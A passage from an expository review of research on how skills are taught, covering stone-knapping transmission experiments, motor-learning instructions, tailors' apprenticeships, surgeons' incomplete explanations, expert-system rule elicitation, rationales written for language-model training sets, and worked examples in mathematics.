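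Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, used five methods to teach 184 students to knap. Each student had five minutes to learn, then up to 20 minutes to make as many good flakes as possible from a new core, and then taught the next student in a chain. A trained experimenter taught the first student in each chain. Each method had six chains, four of up to five students and two of up to ten. Where teaching was allowed, teachers earned more if their pupils did well. The table gives the researchers' estimates for the first student in a chain.

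| Method | What the learner had to go on | Blows that made a usable flake | Flakes that were usable | Usable flakes made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | The tutor's finished flakes | 3% | 55% | 16 |
| Imitation | Watching the tutor work | 4% | 58% | 18 |
| Basic teaching | The tutor also slows down, turns to give a clear view and adjusts the learner's grip | 6% | 72% | 20 |
| Gestural teaching | Tutor and learner can also gesture | 7% | 72% | 22 |
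| Verbal teaching | Tutor and learner can also speak | 10% | 73% | 25 |

Learners who watched a tutor did very little better than those who only had the finished flakes. The share of usable flakes rose most when the tutor began to adjust the learner's grip and slow down, and adding speech barely changed that share. Speech seems to have helped more with choosing where to strike, since it raised the number of blows that produced anything useful.

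It is less certain how much speech added to gesture. The plausible range for usable flakes per blow was 5 to 10 percent with gesture and 7 to 16 percent with speech. Morgan and colleagues report strong evidence for speech across their six measures taken together. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, object that speech wasn't significantly better than gesture on any one of them. Both claims can be right if speech gave a small advantage on most measures.

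### What survived the chain

The advantage of teaching didn't last, and by the fifth student in a chain, success per blow and the share of usable flakes were about the same across methods. In chains where students saw only finished flakes, performance didn't decline from one student to the next, which suggests that they were already at the level a person reaches by intuition and a few minutes of trial and error.

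In the chains with speech, the researchers transcribed what people said and marked each statement about knapping as correct or incorrect. People said less as the chain went on, and a smaller share of what they said was correct. Statements about the platform angle and the ridges soon became inaccurate. Advice about the platform edge stayed accurate for longer, and advice about how hard to hit showed no clear decline.

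The advice that survived is easy to check, because a learner can see the edge and tell at once whether a blow was too weak. But "angle" means little to someone who hasn't yet found out which angles work. Morgan and colleagues suggest that terms such as "platform angle" help because they divide the task into parts and give students a framework for teaching others. The transcripts only partly support this. Students passed on the idea of the angle, but what they said about it was among the first things to go wrong, so having a name for it didn't preserve the knowledge.

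The researchers attribute the collapse to the short learning time. In earlier chain experiments, knowledge lasted longer when people could practise alone between lessons. Here, every teacher after the first had been a beginner less than an hour before. These teachers could repeat what the tutor had said but had too little experience to notice when it was garbled.

Learners who were allowed to speak could also gesture, so that experiment doesn't show what speech does alone. Cataldo and colleagues tested speech and gesture separately with 71 students, who also had five minutes of teaching, this time from a skilled knapper. On average, 15 percent of the flakes were usable after no instruction, 19 percent after speech alone, 27 percent after gesture alone and 30 percent after both. Speech alone was not significantly better than no instruction on any of four measures, and adding speech to gesture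 made no significant difference either. The group with no instruction had only 10 members and the group with both kinds had only 11, so this experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

In two of three ratings, students taught by speech alone were more satisfied with their instruction than students who got none, though their flakes were no better. A learner's feeling that an explanation helped is therefore weak evidence that it did. The result also fits the chick experiment, where the sheet used sketches as well as words. An instruction like "Hit near the edge" is more useful when the teacher can point to the edge.

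### Copying what the hands can't do yet

A clear explanation can also lead a beginner to attempt the wrong task. In *The Role of Verbal Interaction During Experimental Bifacial Stone Tool Manufacture*, Putt, Woods and Franciscus (2014) studied 24 beginners learning to make bifaces, larger tools that the knapper shapes on both sides. One instructor with more than ten years' experience taught them in two groups, for an hour a week over five weeks. He explained the work to 13 of them and taught the other 11 without speaking, by demonstrating, pointing and handling the stones.

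An outside expert who knew nothing about the experiment rated the finished tools and found no reliable difference in quality between the two groups. Measurements of the tools' symmetry showed no difference either. But learners who had heard explanations made thicker waste flakes and left more marks from failed blows. The silent group's flakes were thinner for their size, which Putt and colleagues count as more efficient, and that group improved more from week to week.

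The researchers think the explanations led learners to copy the instructor too closely. He prepared large platforms that beginners can't yet strike properly, and learners who had heard about them tried to do the same. The silent group may not have realised they should aim for platforms, so they kept knocking off small flakes until the stone looked right. If so, the explanations did convey part of the hidden structure, but before the learners could use it.

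There are other possible explanations. The silent group produced almost twice as many pieces from about the same weight of stone, so they probably got more practice at striking. The instructor spent about as long teaching each group, so his talking didn't reduce the time available, but learners in the speaking group may have struck less often because they were preparing their platforms. They may also have produced fewer flakes because they worked more economically. The groups were small and the learners' dexterity wasn't tested beforehand, so a few clumsy members could have affected the result.

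### Rules, images and attention

Sports coaches and physiotherapists have long debated how to talk about movement without making it worse. One proposal is to replace a list of rules with an analogy, on the theory that a single image leaves the learner with less to keep in mind. *Implicit and Explicit Motor Learning Interventions Have Similar Effects on Walking Speed*, a randomised trial with people recovering from strokes, compared the two. Therapists asked some patients to imagine, for example, following footprints in the sand, and gave others detailed instructions to place one foot in front of the other, land on the heel, roll forward and push off with the toes. Walking speed improved about equally in both groups.

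Advocates of learning without rules also expect skills learned this way to hold up better when the performer has to think about something else. *Does implicit motor learning lead to greater automatization of motor skills*, a systematic review, covered 13 comparisons in tasks such as golf putting and balancing. In each, one group practised in a way meant to prevent errors, so that they would have little reason to form rules, while the other made errors or received explicit instruction. In tests within a day of practice, no comparison found a significant difference when people did only the task they had practised. When they also had to do a second task such as counting tones, two comparisons favoured the group meant to learn without rules, nine found no difference and two had no usable measure.

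Both analogies and explicit instructions can help people learn a movement. In one task in *Analogies can speed up the motor learning process* (Zacks and Friedman, 2020), people drew lines to connect dots, and those who received an analogy or explicit instructions learned to join separate strokes more smoothly. The order may matter too. In *Study of the synergistic effect of analogical and explicit learning*, young tennis beginners who heard an analogy for the forehand before the rules did better on a later test than those who heard the rules first or alternated between the two. The analogy may give beginners a rough version of the whole stroke, which the rules can then correct, but this is one result from one sport.

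A larger body of research concerns where learners should direct their attention. In 1998, Gabriele Wulf and colleagues found that people learned to use a ski simulator better when told to focus on its wheels rather than on their feet. Researchers use "external focus" to mean attention to a movement's effect and "internal focus" to mean attention to the body. In *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning*, Chua and colleagues (2021) argued that changing one or two words of an instruction could produce distinct differences in learning. In their meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, external focus had an advantage of 0.58 on tests of retention and 0.26 on immediate performance.

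Much of this advantage may come from selective publication. If journals publish successes more readily than failures, the average of the published studies will be too high. McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus*, reanalysed the same studies with several models of how unfavourable results might go unreported. The estimated advantage fell to 0.15 for retention, 0.09 for transfer and 0.01 for immediate performance. For immediate performance, the data were 5.75 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. For retention, they were only 1.3 times as likely, which is very weak evidence.

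The dispute continues. *The farther, the better?*, a later meta-analysis, pooled eleven studies and found an advantage of 0.59 for focusing on a distant effect rather than on the body, with a wide margin of error. In *Beyond the pooled mean*, Zeng, Zhang and Wang (2026) reanalysed 200 published results. The average for every outcome favoured external focus, but the range in which a new study's result might fall always included zero. The contrary evidence was strongest for transfer to new situations. A coach who says "watch the wheels" is therefore unlikely to do harm, but can't count on those words to improve what the learner can do later or in a new situation.

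### What tailors say to their apprentices

Experiments on movement usually last minutes or weeks, while craft training takes years. Jean Lave, whose account of a tailoring shop inspired cognitive apprenticeship, observed Vai and Gola tailors in Monrovia, Liberia, between 1973 and 1978. About 250 masters and apprentices worked there in a row of small shops, mostly making cheap trousers. According to *Situated Learning* (Lave and Wenger, 1991), an apprenticeship lasted five years on average, and apprentices had constant opportunities to watch masters and other apprentices make whole garments.

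Lave argues in *Teaching, as Learning, in Practice* that deliberate teaching often has little or no visible effect on what apprentices learn. Among the tailors she describes, masters mattered mostly as examples of what an apprentice would become. Many masters took a new apprentice only every few years, so a newcomer usually worked beside a more experienced one. Apprentices progressed from making informal clothes to formal ones, which also taught them which clothes mattered on which occasions. At least 85 percent of apprentices finished their training and went on working as tailors.

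Masters did teach some things outright. Lave (1977), in *Tailor-made Experiments and Evaluating the Intellectual Consequences of Apprenticeship Training*, reports that apprentices learned numbers and arithmetic when someone taught them to use a measuring tape. Verbal teaching makes sense here because nobody can work out what the marks on a tape mean by watching a tailor hold it against a leg. Apprentices immediately used the arithmetic in cutting and sewing. The tailors also challenged each other to guess the waist sizes of trousers, which gave them practice in judging by eye.

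Lave turned these contests into a test of transfer. She asked tailors to estimate the size of trouser waistbands, then loops of string, straight lengths of string and pieces of wood. In another task, they worked out hip and fly measurements from waist sizes, some ordinary and some absurdly large or small. She predicted that tailoring experience would help less as the problems became less familiar, and her preliminary results agreed. Five years of watching and sewing apparently produced a skill that applied mainly to trousers. But she was still analysing the data and gave no figures, and she had no comparison group whose masters explained more.

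Other crafts involve more talk. Putt and colleagues cite Dietrich Stout's observation that conversation between expert and apprentice plays a large part in making stone adzes in Irian Jaya, Indonesia, especially when the ideas are complex. The difference may come from the material, since a flint flake, unlike a garment, shows little of how it was made.

### Which guidance reached which part

People learned the visual part of a craft from cues and simple rules, and learned it quickly when the cue had a definite location and a shape they could already name. Tutors who slowed down and adjusted a learner's grip improved the learner's stone flakes without speaking. Speech combined with gesture helped beginners choose where to strike the stone, but the finer points were lost when people who had barely practised passed them on. In the tailors' shops, apprentices were taught the measuring tape and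 its numbers directly, but picked up most of the sewing by working.

None of this guidance replaced practice in controlling a blow, handling a live chick or recognising a type that turns up a few times in a thousand birds. But a teacher can make that practice more productive by choosing when to give the guidance. The results with the bifaces suggest waiting to describe an expert's platform until the learner can strike a simpler one, and those with the chick sheet suggest telling the learner where to look before the first bird.

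## How much of their skill can experts put into words?

Advice about when to explain something only helps teachers who can explain it, and experts often leave out much of what they do. The clearest measurements come from surgery, where researchers have filmed surgeons teaching a procedure and compared what the surgeons said with a list of its steps and decisions.

### What surgeons leave unsaid

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Each had a trainee watching who had little experience of the procedure. The researchers told the surgeons to think out loud and to describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible. They then interviewed the surgeons, used the interviews to draw up a list of 26 essential steps and a list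 of decisions, and checked the films against both. (The article gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others.)

| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

In the middle column, surgeons got credit for a step only if they said how to do it. One step on the list is to remove loops in the sigmoid, the S-shaped stretch of bowel just above the rectum. A trainee who hears only that knows what the surgeon is about to do but couldn't do it. Surgeon C mentioned half of the steps and explained how to do about a quarter. The listed decisions include how hard to push without causing harm, which a trainee can't judge by watching someone else push.

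All three surgeons were known in their department as outstanding teachers. Sullivan and her co-authors think that practice had made the steps automatic, so the surgeons no longer had conscious access to them. That can't explain every gap, because the list also includes obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works. A surgeon might skip these because any trainee already knows about them.

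*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) also found gaps when three surgeons taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. On average, they left out 51 percent of the actions, 71 percent of the relevant clinical knowledge and 73 percent of the decisions. They explained how to perform only 13 percent of the actions, or between three and four of the 27.

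### What counts as a complete account

These percentages depend on the list of steps against which each surgeon's account is checked. Sullivan's team found no accepted list for a colonoscopy, so they built one from interviews with the same three surgeons. For the cricothyrotomy, the researchers also interviewed three more surgeons. Pooling several accounts recovers steps that one person forgot, but the longer list also raises everyone's omission rate.

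Suppose three surgeons each describe ten steps, six that all three mention and four that only that surgeon mentions. The combined list has 6 + 12 = 18 steps, so each surgeon has omitted eight, or 44 percent. If a fourth surgeon describes the same six steps and four new ones, the list grows to 22 and each surgeon's omission rate rises to 55 percent, even though each still describes ten steps. Some of the extra steps may also be different ways of doing the same thing, in which case a surgeon who leaves one out hasn't forgotten anything.

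Experts' lists of the steps in the same skill can differ a lot. Yeung, McMillan and colleagues (2017), in *Developing Cognitive Task Analysis–based Educational Videos for Basic Surgical Skills*, recorded and interviewed three surgeons for each of several skills, such as stitching a wound and splinting a hand. The combined lists had 12 to 29 steps, depending on the skill. Only 30 to 48 percent of the steps appeared in all three surgeons' lists, and each surgeon omitted 27 to 40 percent on average. The surgeons checked the combined lists for accuracy, which should have removed mistakes, but some steps may still be personal habits.

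An omission rate therefore can't measure what share of an expert's knowledge stays hidden. Such a list is more useful for comparing what the same people say under different conditions. When the cricothyrotomy surgeons described the operation unprompted in an interview, they covered 20 of the 46 items on average. After the interviewer's questions, they had covered 31.

### Getting the rest by asking

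Researchers call this kind of questioning cognitive task analysis. It combines structured interviews with observation to recover the steps and decisions that experts leave out when they teach. For the colonoscopy, the interviewer reviewed each surgeon's film and asked about the thinking behind the actions it showed. *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) describes a fuller version for the cricothyrotomy.

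The researchers interviewed six trauma surgeons separately. They asked each surgeon about the operation's goal, equipment and main steps, when to operate and when not to, and how to tell whether the result was good enough. At every decision, they asked what the alternatives were and what conditions would lead the surgeon to choose each one. They wrote up each interview as a procedure and sent it back to that surgeon to correct. They then merged the six versions into one and sent it to all six for another round of corrections. From the final version they made a checklist, slides, a script for the instructor and a written guide for students to use while practising.

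Putting experts' skill into words takes a lot of work. Sullivan and her co-authors spent about 30 hours doing this for colonoscopy, and they cite an estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture each hour of expertise.

Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 12 medical students and trainee surgeons to a course based on the interviews and 14 to the usual course. Both groups had a lecture, a demonstration on a model, and guided practice with feedback. Surgeons who didn't know which course each person had taken scored them as they operated on a model. The group with the new course averaged 17.75 points out of 19, and the other group 15.14, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for a change in teaching materials. The groups did not differ significantly on a written test of the same procedure, so the new material seems to have helped mainly with carrying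 out the steps.

The comparison has two weaknesses. One of the surgeons the researchers had interviewed taught the new course, while someone else taught the usual one. The researchers also based both the new course and the scoring checklist on the same interviews, so one group had lessons written around the items that earned points. A trial that measured complications in patients would avoid the second problem. Sullivan and her co-authors mention two earlier randomised trials in surgery that also favoured courses based on such interviews.

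### Unnoticed, unsaid or untrue

A surgeon who leaves a step out of an explanation may not have noticed performing it, or may have chosen not to mention it because it seemed obvious or the trainee already had enough to take in. Experts can also explain their actions with plausible reasons that aren't the real ones.

Questions work best on what experts know but haven't said. When questioned, the cricothyrotomy surgeons added 11 items, about a quarter of the list, so they could evidently report these. It is less clear why they still left out 15. They may have done some of them without noticing, and may not have done others at all.

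If experts don't notice what they do, an interviewer needs evidence besides their answers. Biederman and Shiffrar, for example, got their rule for sexing chicks from photographs on which an expert had circled the relevant area.

False accounts are the hardest to detect because nothing seems to be missing, and they can be worse for a learner than no account at all. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. The result shows that people can sincerely deny what influenced them, but it can't show how often a surgeon's reasons are wrong, because these were shoppers making a trivial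 choice.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who began studying verbal reports in the late 1970s, argued that the reliability of these reports depends on what the researcher asks for. People who voice their thoughts as they work report what is already on their minds, but people who have to explain their actions must come up with information they might not otherwise have considered, and this can change how they do the task. For example, someone choosing between options may look for the one that is easiest to defend instead of the best one.

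A meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) supports the distinction between thinking aloud and describing or explaining what one is doing. It covered 94 comparisons between people who spoke while doing a task and people who did it silently, with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud made almost no difference to performance (a correlation of −0.03), but people who described or explained what they were doing performed better than those who kept silent. Both kinds of speaking tended to slow people down. Some researchers still dispute the result for thinking aloud, particularly for recognising faces and for puzzles that people solve by sudden insight.

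If people perform just as well while thinking aloud, that suggests that speaking doesn't disturb their thinking. It doesn't show that their reports are complete, since experts may perform some steps automatically, without any thought they could voice. The colonoscopy surgeons were also instructed to think aloud and describe every step at the same time.

### Whether better performers give better instructions

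Even when experts put their knowledge into words, a novice may not be able to use it. In *Bothered by Abstraction* (2001), Pamela Hinds, Michael Patterson and Jeffrey Pfeffer asked experts and beginners to explain to novices how to wire an electronic circuit. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. Novices instructed by beginners did better at that task, but those instructed by experts did better at a different task in the same field.

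This makes sense if the beginners told learners which clip to attach a wire to, while the experts explained what the wire was for. The first kind of instruction is easier to follow, but it applies only to that circuit, much as "top left" applied only to one screen in the object game. Testing only the original task would have made the beginners look like the better teachers, even though the experts' instructions transferred better.

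But experts' explanations may have helped with transfer because they tend to connect their parts better, rather than because they are more abstract. *Experts' Explanations Engage Novices in Deep-Processing* (Lachner and Nückles, 2013) examines this cohesion. In a later pair of studies, cohesion accounted for most of the advantage on transfer problems, while abstractness made no difference. Novices who read experts' explanations thought harder about the content, whereas those who read explanations by people of intermediate skill mostly paraphrased them.

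Skill also varies among people who are far from expert, and their skill seems to predict little about the quality of their advice. *Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022) reports several experiments with 8,693 adults in total. The main one, summarized in the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice*, used a word game in which players have 60 seconds to form as many words as possible from a board of letters. One hundred advisers played six rounds and then wrote tips for future players. Another 2,085 people played one round, and some of them read a randomly chosen adviser's tips before playing five more.

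Advice helped, but the best players' advice helped no more than anyone else's. Players who received the best players' advice thought it had helped them more, although they knew nothing about who had written it. To find out why, two assistants who didn't know the purpose of the research rated the tips on seven properties, such as how clear, authoritative or obvious they were. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful players thought the advice was, and it was unrelated to how much they improved. Satisfaction was also a poor guide to improvement in one of the stone-knapping experiments.

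A similar experiment with darts had much the same result. Most people have a fair idea how to do either task without help. An adviser's skill probably matters more in a colonoscopy, where a beginner doesn't know the steps. Still, the experiment is evidence against judging advice by its length or by how useful it feels.

### Rules for machines

Computer scientists ran into the same difficulties in the 1970s and 1980s, when they tried to build experts' knowledge into programs called expert systems. These programs stored the knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, draw this conclusion". To get the rules, a programmer would ask a specialist how they made their decisions and write down the answers.

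Getting specialists to state their rules was slow, even though they were confident that they could. The builders of DENDRAL, an early program for working out the structure of molecules, already saw this work as a bottleneck, according to the chapter *Knowledge Engineering*. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, reports that tests in his Edinburgh laboratory found the bottleneck was worse for complex skills, where experts could put a smaller share of what they knew into words. He also noticed that experts train human apprentices mostly by working through a careful series of examples, and seldom recite rules. Michie proposed teaching machines the same way, by giving a program cases that an expert had already decided and letting it work out the rules.

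*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes a University of Illinois program that used a grower's answers about things like the month, the rainfall and the state of the leaves to suggest which of 17 diseases the plants had. The project compared two sets of rules for the program. One was based on how plant pathologists said they made diagnoses, and the other was derived by a learning program from several hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed.

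The pathologists distinguished between important signs of a disease and signs that supported the diagnosis. The researchers gave the important signs 80 percent of the weight and the supporting ones 20 percent. For powdery mildew, the important signs are that it is August or September, the leaves look abnormal, and mildew is growing on their upper surface. The supporting signs are low rainfall and normal or above-normal temperatures. A plant with all three important signs and one of the two supporting ones scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. In the researchers' example, the same plant scores 0.79 for downy mildew, which shares many of the signs. The program lists powdery mildew first, and it also suggests downy mildew because the two scores are less than 0.2 apart.

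The researchers tried both sets of rules on 340 cases.

| Result | Rules the pathologists stated | Rules derived from cases |
|---|---|---|
| First suggestion correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among the suggestions | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |

The pathologists' rules nearly always put the right disease on the list, so the pathologists had evidently named useful signs. The rules were much worse at ranking similar diseases. Translating them into numbers may explain some of this, since the researchers used the same 80 and 20 percent weights for every disease in these tests, while a pathologist looking at a plant may weigh the signs differently each time. But the cases contained enough information for a program to do far better.

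*Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1999, reprinted from 1980) had already reported that rules a computer derived from examples did better than rules an expert stated. Michie gives figures for an early version of the comparison, which used 376 new cases. The plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen's stated rules were 83 percent accurate, while the derived rules got all but one case right. After seeing this result, Jacobsen worked on his rules until they reached 93 percent, then adopted the program's version as his reference.

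Jacobsen was able to close more than half of the gap by revising his rules, which suggests that he could put into words some of what he had left out. But he only learned that something was missing when the rules were tested on real cases. The program also relied on experts' words, since it could only use features that someone had told it to record. Michie found that experts could easily name relevant features, though they often included some that turned out not to matter. In the soybean project, experts could apparently say which features to look at more reliably than how to combine them.

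A rule can also work well and still leave out most of what a learner needs. MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, advised doctors on bacterial infections. When researchers tried to use its rules to teach medical students, the teaching program could quote a rule but couldn't justify it. Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* explains that the people who wrote the rules had built their strategy into details such as the order of the conditions, without recording it anywhere. They had also left out the disease processes that made the rules true. For example, one rule advises against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children but doesn't mention that the drug can permanently stain growing teeth. A student who knows only the rule can't tell that a doctor might reasonably break it to save a child's life.

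The missing reasons could be added to the program, but they don't show that its rules are correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) wrote that he had come to see such explanations as accounts, written afterwards, of why someone had added a rule. He and his colleagues had once thought of them as objective proof that the rule was right. The explanations are still useful to anyone who has to interpret or improve the rule later.

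### Explanations written for language models

The rationales that AI developers pay people to write may resemble the surgeons' first, unprompted accounts. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors write about 8,500 school mathematics problems with solutions in ordinary sentences. Like the surgeons, the writers were told to explain as much as possible. Other contractors then solved the problems independently, and the researchers repaired or removed any problem where the final answers differed. In a further check on a smaller sample, answers still differed for 1.7 percent of the problems.

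Harder subjects need specialists, so for *GPQA* (2023), a test of biology, physics and chemistry, David Rein and colleagues hired people who had or were working towards a doctorate. Each writer submitted a question with an explanation. Another specialist in the field tried to answer the question, then read the explanation and commented on the question. The writer could then revise it.

Both procedures can catch wrong answers, and a specialist who reads an explanation may also catch faulty reasoning. Missing steps are harder to catch, because a reader who knows the subject can fill them in without noticing. A second surgeon in the room might have found nothing missing from the colonoscopy lessons either. Someone who can't yet do the task would be better at judging whether an explanation is complete, as would an interviewer who asks what else the writer considered at each decision.

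Interviewing the author of every rationale would take far too long at anything like the surgeons' 30 hours a procedure, but a developer could interview a small sample to estimate how much the other rationales leave out. For tasks with clear answers, the developer can use a quicker check from the soybean project, which is to have someone apply only the experts' stated reasons to new cases and see how often they lead to the experts' answers. If they often don't, the answers contain information that the explanations lack, and a model trained on enough of both may be able to learn it from the answers.

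## Do worked solutions teach better than practice, and for whom?

Schoolbooks contained written solutions long before AI developers began paying for them, mostly as worked examples for students to study. A worked example usually shows a procedure as beginners should learn it, as Hoogerheide and Roelle point out, so it leaves out an expert's false starts and often the reasons for the steps. But it gives every student a complete and correct solution, which a beginner working alone may never reach.

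*Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) reviews the experiments that led many psychologists to disagree with putting practice first, as many educators used to do. It quotes Van Engen, a mathematics education professor, who wrote in 1959 that the best way to teach children to solve problems was to "give them lots of problems to solve".

### The algebra experiments

In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, Sweller and Cooper (1985) began by comparing Year 9, Year 11 and university students. The more experienced students were better at remembering equations and at telling apart equations that looked alike but needed different solutions. This suggested that skill in algebra depends on knowing many types of problem and the moves that suit each one.

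In four further experiments, Sweller and Cooper tested whether students pick up this knowledge faster from worked examples. Students got through examples much more quickly than problems, and afterwards they solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. When study time was equal, they took about half as long and made about a fifth as many errors as students who had only practised, according to Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper. But the advantage appeared only on problems with the same structure as the examples.

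Sweller's explanation, which he later developed into cognitive load theory, is based on the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. A beginner solving 5x + 3 = 2x + 15 must remember the goal (x alone on one side), compare it with the current equation, look for an operation that brings the two closer, and keep track of earlier attempts. Dividing both sides by 5 is allowed and removes the 5, but it gives x + 0.6 = 0.4x + 3, which is no easier to solve. A worked example removes this search, which can take up so much attention that a beginner who finds the answer has little left for noticing which moves worked.

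The table shows the same problem in the main formats that researchers have compared.

| Format | What the student sees |
|---|---|
| Bare practice | Solve 5x + 3 = 2x + 15. |
| Worked example | 5x + 3 = 2x + 15 → 3x + 3 = 15 → 3x = 12 → x = 4 |
| Worked example with labelled subgoals | *Bring the x terms together:* 3x + 3 = 15. *Bring the numbers together:* 3x = 12. *Find one x:* x = 4. |
| Last step removed | 5x + 3 = 2x + 15 → 3x + 3 = 15 → 3x = 12 → ? |
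| Last two steps removed | 5x + 3 = 2x + 15 → 3x + 3 = 15 → ? → ? |

### Too little memory or too little information

Geometry lessons provide some of the best evidence for the role of working memory. Geometry examples often consist of a diagram with a separate written explanation, so students have to remember one while they search the other. Tarmizi and Sweller found that examples in this format were no better than practice, and that students who had practised solved the test problems faster. When they wrote the explanations on the diagram, examples again taught better than practice.

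Atkinson and colleagues also describe an experiment in which some students heard the explanation instead of reading it. When the diagrams were complicated, hearing it helped only if the relevant part of the diagram flashed. The solutions had the same content in each format, so the differences probably came from how easily students could take it in.

*Student Learning* (Lee and Anderson, 2013), a review of research on teaching, describes another explanation, which comes from Koedinger and his colleagues. They think beginners struggle with practice because they lack information. A worked example gives beginners correct steps they can use to work out a rule, while a beginner who is stuck on a problem has little to learn from. A student who solves a problem correctly, however, has in effect produced a worked example. An experiment by Zhu and Simon (1987) fits this account. They arranged problems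 on factoring quadratic expressions so that students seldom went far wrong, and gave them a way to check their answers. These students learned about as much from solving problems as others did from studying examples.

But missing information doesn't fully explain why worked examples help. A computer tutor can give hints to stuck students, which should remove much of the disadvantage of practice. Yet Schwonke and colleagues found that students did better on transfer problems when the tutor started with worked examples and gradually removed steps than when it only helped them practise. The two accounts are compatible, since a beginner can be short of both memory and information.

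### How large the benefit is

For *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (2023), Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues screened 8,033 abstracts and found 55 suitable studies with 181 effect sizes. On average, students who studied worked examples scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than the comparison group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who studied examples did better than about 68 percent of that group. Most of the articles were about middle-school algebra or geometry, according to the University of Delaware, where Barbieri works.

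Students who study worked examples normally practise too. In a typical experiment, as the Learning Scientists explain in a guest post on worked examples, one group alternates between examples and problems while the other only solves problems. Carroll (1994) taught high-school students to turn phrases such as "five less than a number" into algebra. One group got 12 examples, each followed by a problem, and the other got the same 24 items as problems. The students with examples finished sooner, needed less help from the teacher and made fewer errors on later tests, which included some transfer problems. The evidence therefore supports replacing about half of a beginner's exercises with examples, but not all of them.

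The effects also varied widely around the average. Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues (2022) presented an earlier version of the same meta-analysis with 185 effect sizes, which ranged from −1.80 to 4.66. In 41 cases, more than a fifth, the students with examples did worse. Chance accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation between results. The researchers tested whether the type of example, how students received it, their school level or the topic explained the rest, and none did.

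### Beyond copies of the example

Sweller and Cooper's students improved only on problems with the same structure as the examples, so later researchers looked for examples that would also help with problems with a different structure. Richard Catrambone tried marking the subgoals in the examples. A student who remembers only "subtract 2x" from the example in the table will turn 7 − 2x = 4x + 1 into 7 − 4x = 2x + 1, which still has x on both sides. If the student remembers that the subgoal was to bring the x terms together, they can see that they need to add 2x instead.

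In Catrambone's first experiment, with Keith Holyoak, college students studied four examples about the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability that a random event happens a given number of times. Students whose examples had marked subgoals did better on one of the unfamiliar test problems and about the same on most of the others. The advantage on unfamiliar problems was more consistent in later experiments.

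Labels helped students even when their wording gave little information about the subgoal, and in some experiments, putting each group of steps on a separate line worked just as well. Catrambone concluded that grouping the steps leads students to ask themselves why those steps belong together. So part of the apparent effect of a verbal explanation may come from showing where each part of a solution begins and ends.

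The choice of examples also affects what students learn. Quilici and Mayer taught students to recognise which statistical test a problem called for. One group saw a single story for each test. For example, every problem that needs a t test, which compares two averages, might be about rainfall, and every problem that needs a correlation might be about typing speed. These students could get every example right by looking at the story alone. Another group saw the same set of stories with every test, so the story gave no clue. This second group chose the right test more often on new problems.

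Varied problems can also overload beginners. Paas and Van Merriënboer gave technical students geometry problems of either one kind or two. Variety improved transfer more for students who studied the solutions than for those who had to solve the problems themselves. This suggests that students can benefit from seeing how problems differ if they don't also have to search for each solution.

### When examples stop helping

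Worked examples help less as learners improve, and eventually they can be worse than practice. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Kalyuga and colleagues (2001) found it among trade apprentices learning to program controllers for relay circuits. Apprentices who studied examples as well as solving problems did better early in the training, but by the end those who had only solved problems were ahead.

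According to cognitive load theory, apprentices who already know the standard circuits no longer need to search for a solution, so a worked example doesn't save them any searching. Koedinger and colleagues say that advanced learners mainly need to become quicker and more precise, which they can do only by solving problems. Both explanations predict the reversal, so it can't show which is right.

Atkinson and colleagues connect the usefulness of worked examples with a four-stage model of how people acquire a skill. Learners begin by imitating an example, then work from rules they can state. With practice they become fast and stop consulting the rules, and eventually they remember many solutions outright. Examples are most useful when learners are imitating and beginning to form rules, while speed comes from practice.

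Practice without guidance also takes time to work. Brunstein and colleagues (2009) gave college students algebra-like problems in an unfamiliar graphical notation. Some students received verbal directions, some a demonstration, some both and some neither. Those who received neither made the most errors at first but the fewest by the end. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a quarter as many practice problems, about half of the uninstructed students felt lost and wanted to quit, and the rest did worse than the instructed students.

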